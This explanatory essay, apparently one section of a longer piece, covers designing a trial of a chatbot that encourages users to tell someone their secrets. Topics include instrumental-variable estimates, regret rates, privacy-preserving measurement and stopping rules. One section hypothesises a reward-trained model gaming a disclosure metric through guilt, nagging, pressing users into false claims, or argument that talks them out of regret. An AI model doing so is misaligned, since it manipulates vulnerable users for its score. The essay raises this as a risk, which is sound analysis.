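Suppose the researchers also want to know whether telling someone makes people less lonely. Comparing those who told with those who didn't could mislead them, because people who confide tend to have kinder listeners to begin with. Random assignment seems to avoid this problem. The two arms started out alike, and the encouraged arm has three extra tellers in every 100 people. If that arm ends up less lonely by an average of 0.009 standard deviations, and the extra tellers account for all of the difference, then telling reduced their loneliness by an average of 0.009 ÷ 0.03, or 0.3 standard deviations. Statisticians call random assignment used this way an instrument.

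The calculation works only if the chatbot's message affects loneliness solely by getting people to tell someone. But everyone in the arm can read the message, including the 97 in 100 whose actions it doesn't change. Suppose readers feel that the chatbot is sending them away, and this makes each of them 0.01 standard deviations lonelier. The average gain of 0.009 becomes a loss of 0.001, and the estimate falls from 0.3 to about −0.03, so telling someone looks useless even though it helped. If the message instead comforts readers and makes them less lonely by the same amount, the estimate rises to about 0.63, roughly twice the true benefit.

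A larger trial doesn't solve this, because dividing by 0.03 multiplies any side effect by 33 no matter how many people take part. The division also multiplies random error, so with 10,000 people in each arm, the estimate of 0.3 would have a margin of error of about 0.9. Giving the control arm an equally warm message that doesn't mention telling anyone might cancel out the comfort but not the sting.

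Comparing average loneliness in the two arms still shows how the encouragement affects the people who receive it, including any hurt it causes. The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of telling someone, but the company is only deciding whether to send the encouragement.

### Why the number of disclosures is a bad target

The next table gives the remaining figures for the first two arms of the invented trial, with 10,000 people in each. Among those who told someone, 10% in the control arm and 14% in the encouraged arm regret it. Five per cent of the control arm and 8% of the encouraged arm stop confiding in the chatbot.

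| | No encouragement | Encouragement | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told someone | 1,200 | 1,500 | 300 more |
| Told someone and regret it | 120 | 210 | 90 more |
| Told someone and don't regret it | 1,080 | 1,290 | 210 more |
| Stopped confiding in the chatbot | 500 | 800 | 300 more |

The company has to encourage about 33 people for each additional person who tells someone. If telling were all that mattered, that would be a good result for a sentence or two of encouragement.

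The rise in regret from 10% to 14% can hide a much higher rate among people who told because of the encouragement, because the 14% also includes people who would have told anyway. If the 1,200 who would have told anyway regret it at the usual 10%, they account for 120 regrets. The other 90 come from the 300 extra tellers, so their regret rate is 30%. This is plausible, because people who would have kept quiet may have had good reasons to.

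With 210 unregretted tellings and 90 regretted ones, the encouragement does more harm than good if a regretted telling does more than about 2.3 times as much harm as an unregretted one does good. This leaves out any harm to the 300 people who stopped confiding in the chatbot. Some of them may have stopped because they now talk to a wife or a sister, so the researchers would have to check how many had told anyone.

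The first row alone shows a 25% improvement. If the company then trained the model to increase that number, guilt or nagging might earn more reward than a polite question. Suppose a pushier version leads to 1,700 tellings, of which people regret 450. That is 200 more tellings than the gentle version produces, but only 1,250 are unregretted, 40 fewer than with the gentle version. The model might also learn to favour people with the least to lose, or to press users until they claim to have told someone, since a false claim would earn the same reward as a true one.

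Rewarding a chatbot only for disclosures that people don't regret would remove some of these problems, but it would also reward the chatbot for talking people out of their regret. If the drinker talks to it after his wife has moved out, it can raise its score by persuading him that he did the right thing. The company should use these numbers to decide whether to keep a version of the encouragement, but not as training rewards.

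### Measuring without prying

A trial like this gives the company a list of people with secrets, and the follow-up can reveal those secrets to others. For example, a user's wife might be holding his phone when it displays the notification "Did you tell your wife about your drinking?" The questionnaire should be inside the app, and the notification should mention nothing personal. The questionnaire can ask whether the person has told anyone something they first told the chatbot, without naming the secret.

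Participants should opt in to the follow-up before the software assigns them to an arm. If the company asks afterwards, people who disliked the encouragement may refuse more often, and the arms will no longer be comparable. Either way, the result may not apply to the most guarded users, who are less likely to opt in and may have the most to gain or lose.

The benchmarks differ in how much their data intrudes on people's privacy. CoMPASS doesn't intrude at all, because software writes both sides of every conversation, so Singh and colleagues could publish all 800 transcripts for others to check. Kaffee and colleagues used public posts. Liu and colleagues started from tens of thousands of real conversations, removed identifying details and left out minors. They plan to release only versions that an AI has rewritten and people have reviewed. Anthropic tests how its models recover from a bad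 start by having them continue real conversations that users shared anonymously through a feedback button. These conversations can include things a simulated user might never say, but someone who pressed the button to complain about a reply may not have expected the conversation to be used for testing.

The company needs only totals for the results. It can publish how many people in each arm told someone and leave out any group small enough to identify a person, such as widowers over 80 in one town. It can also avoid learning individual answers by using randomized response, in which the app secretly flips a coin before it sends an answer. On heads it sends the truth, and on tails it sends "yes" or "no" at random. Nobody who sees a "yes" from the drinker can tell whether he told his wife, but the company can still work out the average because it knows how often the answers are random. True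 rates of 12% and 15% would show up as 31% and 32.5%. The randomness makes the estimate less precise, so the company would need about seven times as many participants to get the same margin of error.

A trial also needs rules for stopping early, written before it starts. With the invented figures, after the first 2,000 people in each arm, about 160 encouraged people would have stopped confiding in the chatbot, compared with 100 in the control arm. That gap is too large to be due to chance, and the researchers should pause to find out where those people went. Regret would take longer to show clearly, because only about 300 of the 2,000 would have told anyone. Some events should stop the encouragement even if they happen only once, such as a participant losing their home or being beaten after telling the person the chatbot suggested. Since the researchers may not hear of such an event for a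 month, they should recruit slowly at first.

The rules for declaring success should be stricter than the rules for stopping a trial over harm. A false alarm about harm only ends a trial too soon, while a false success could put a useless or harmful message in front of hundreds of millions of people. If researchers check the results five times and count as a success any difference that chance would produce no more than one time in 20, an encouragement that does nothing has about a 14% chance of looking effective in at least one check.

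The company shouldn't make these decisions alone, because it has a commercial and legal interest in the result. An ethics board should approve the messages and the consent form. Researchers the company doesn't pay should register the analysis in advance, as the French team did, and a separate committee should see the interim results and have the power to stop the trial. The advance plan matters because, as in CoMPASS, it makes disagreements countable. Singh and colleagues could count those between their judges only because they had fixed the 24 comparisons beforehand and then published both sets of scores. A company can't publish people's confidences, but it can let outside researchers run their own analysis on its computers and take away only the totals. Their contract should let them publish whatever they find.
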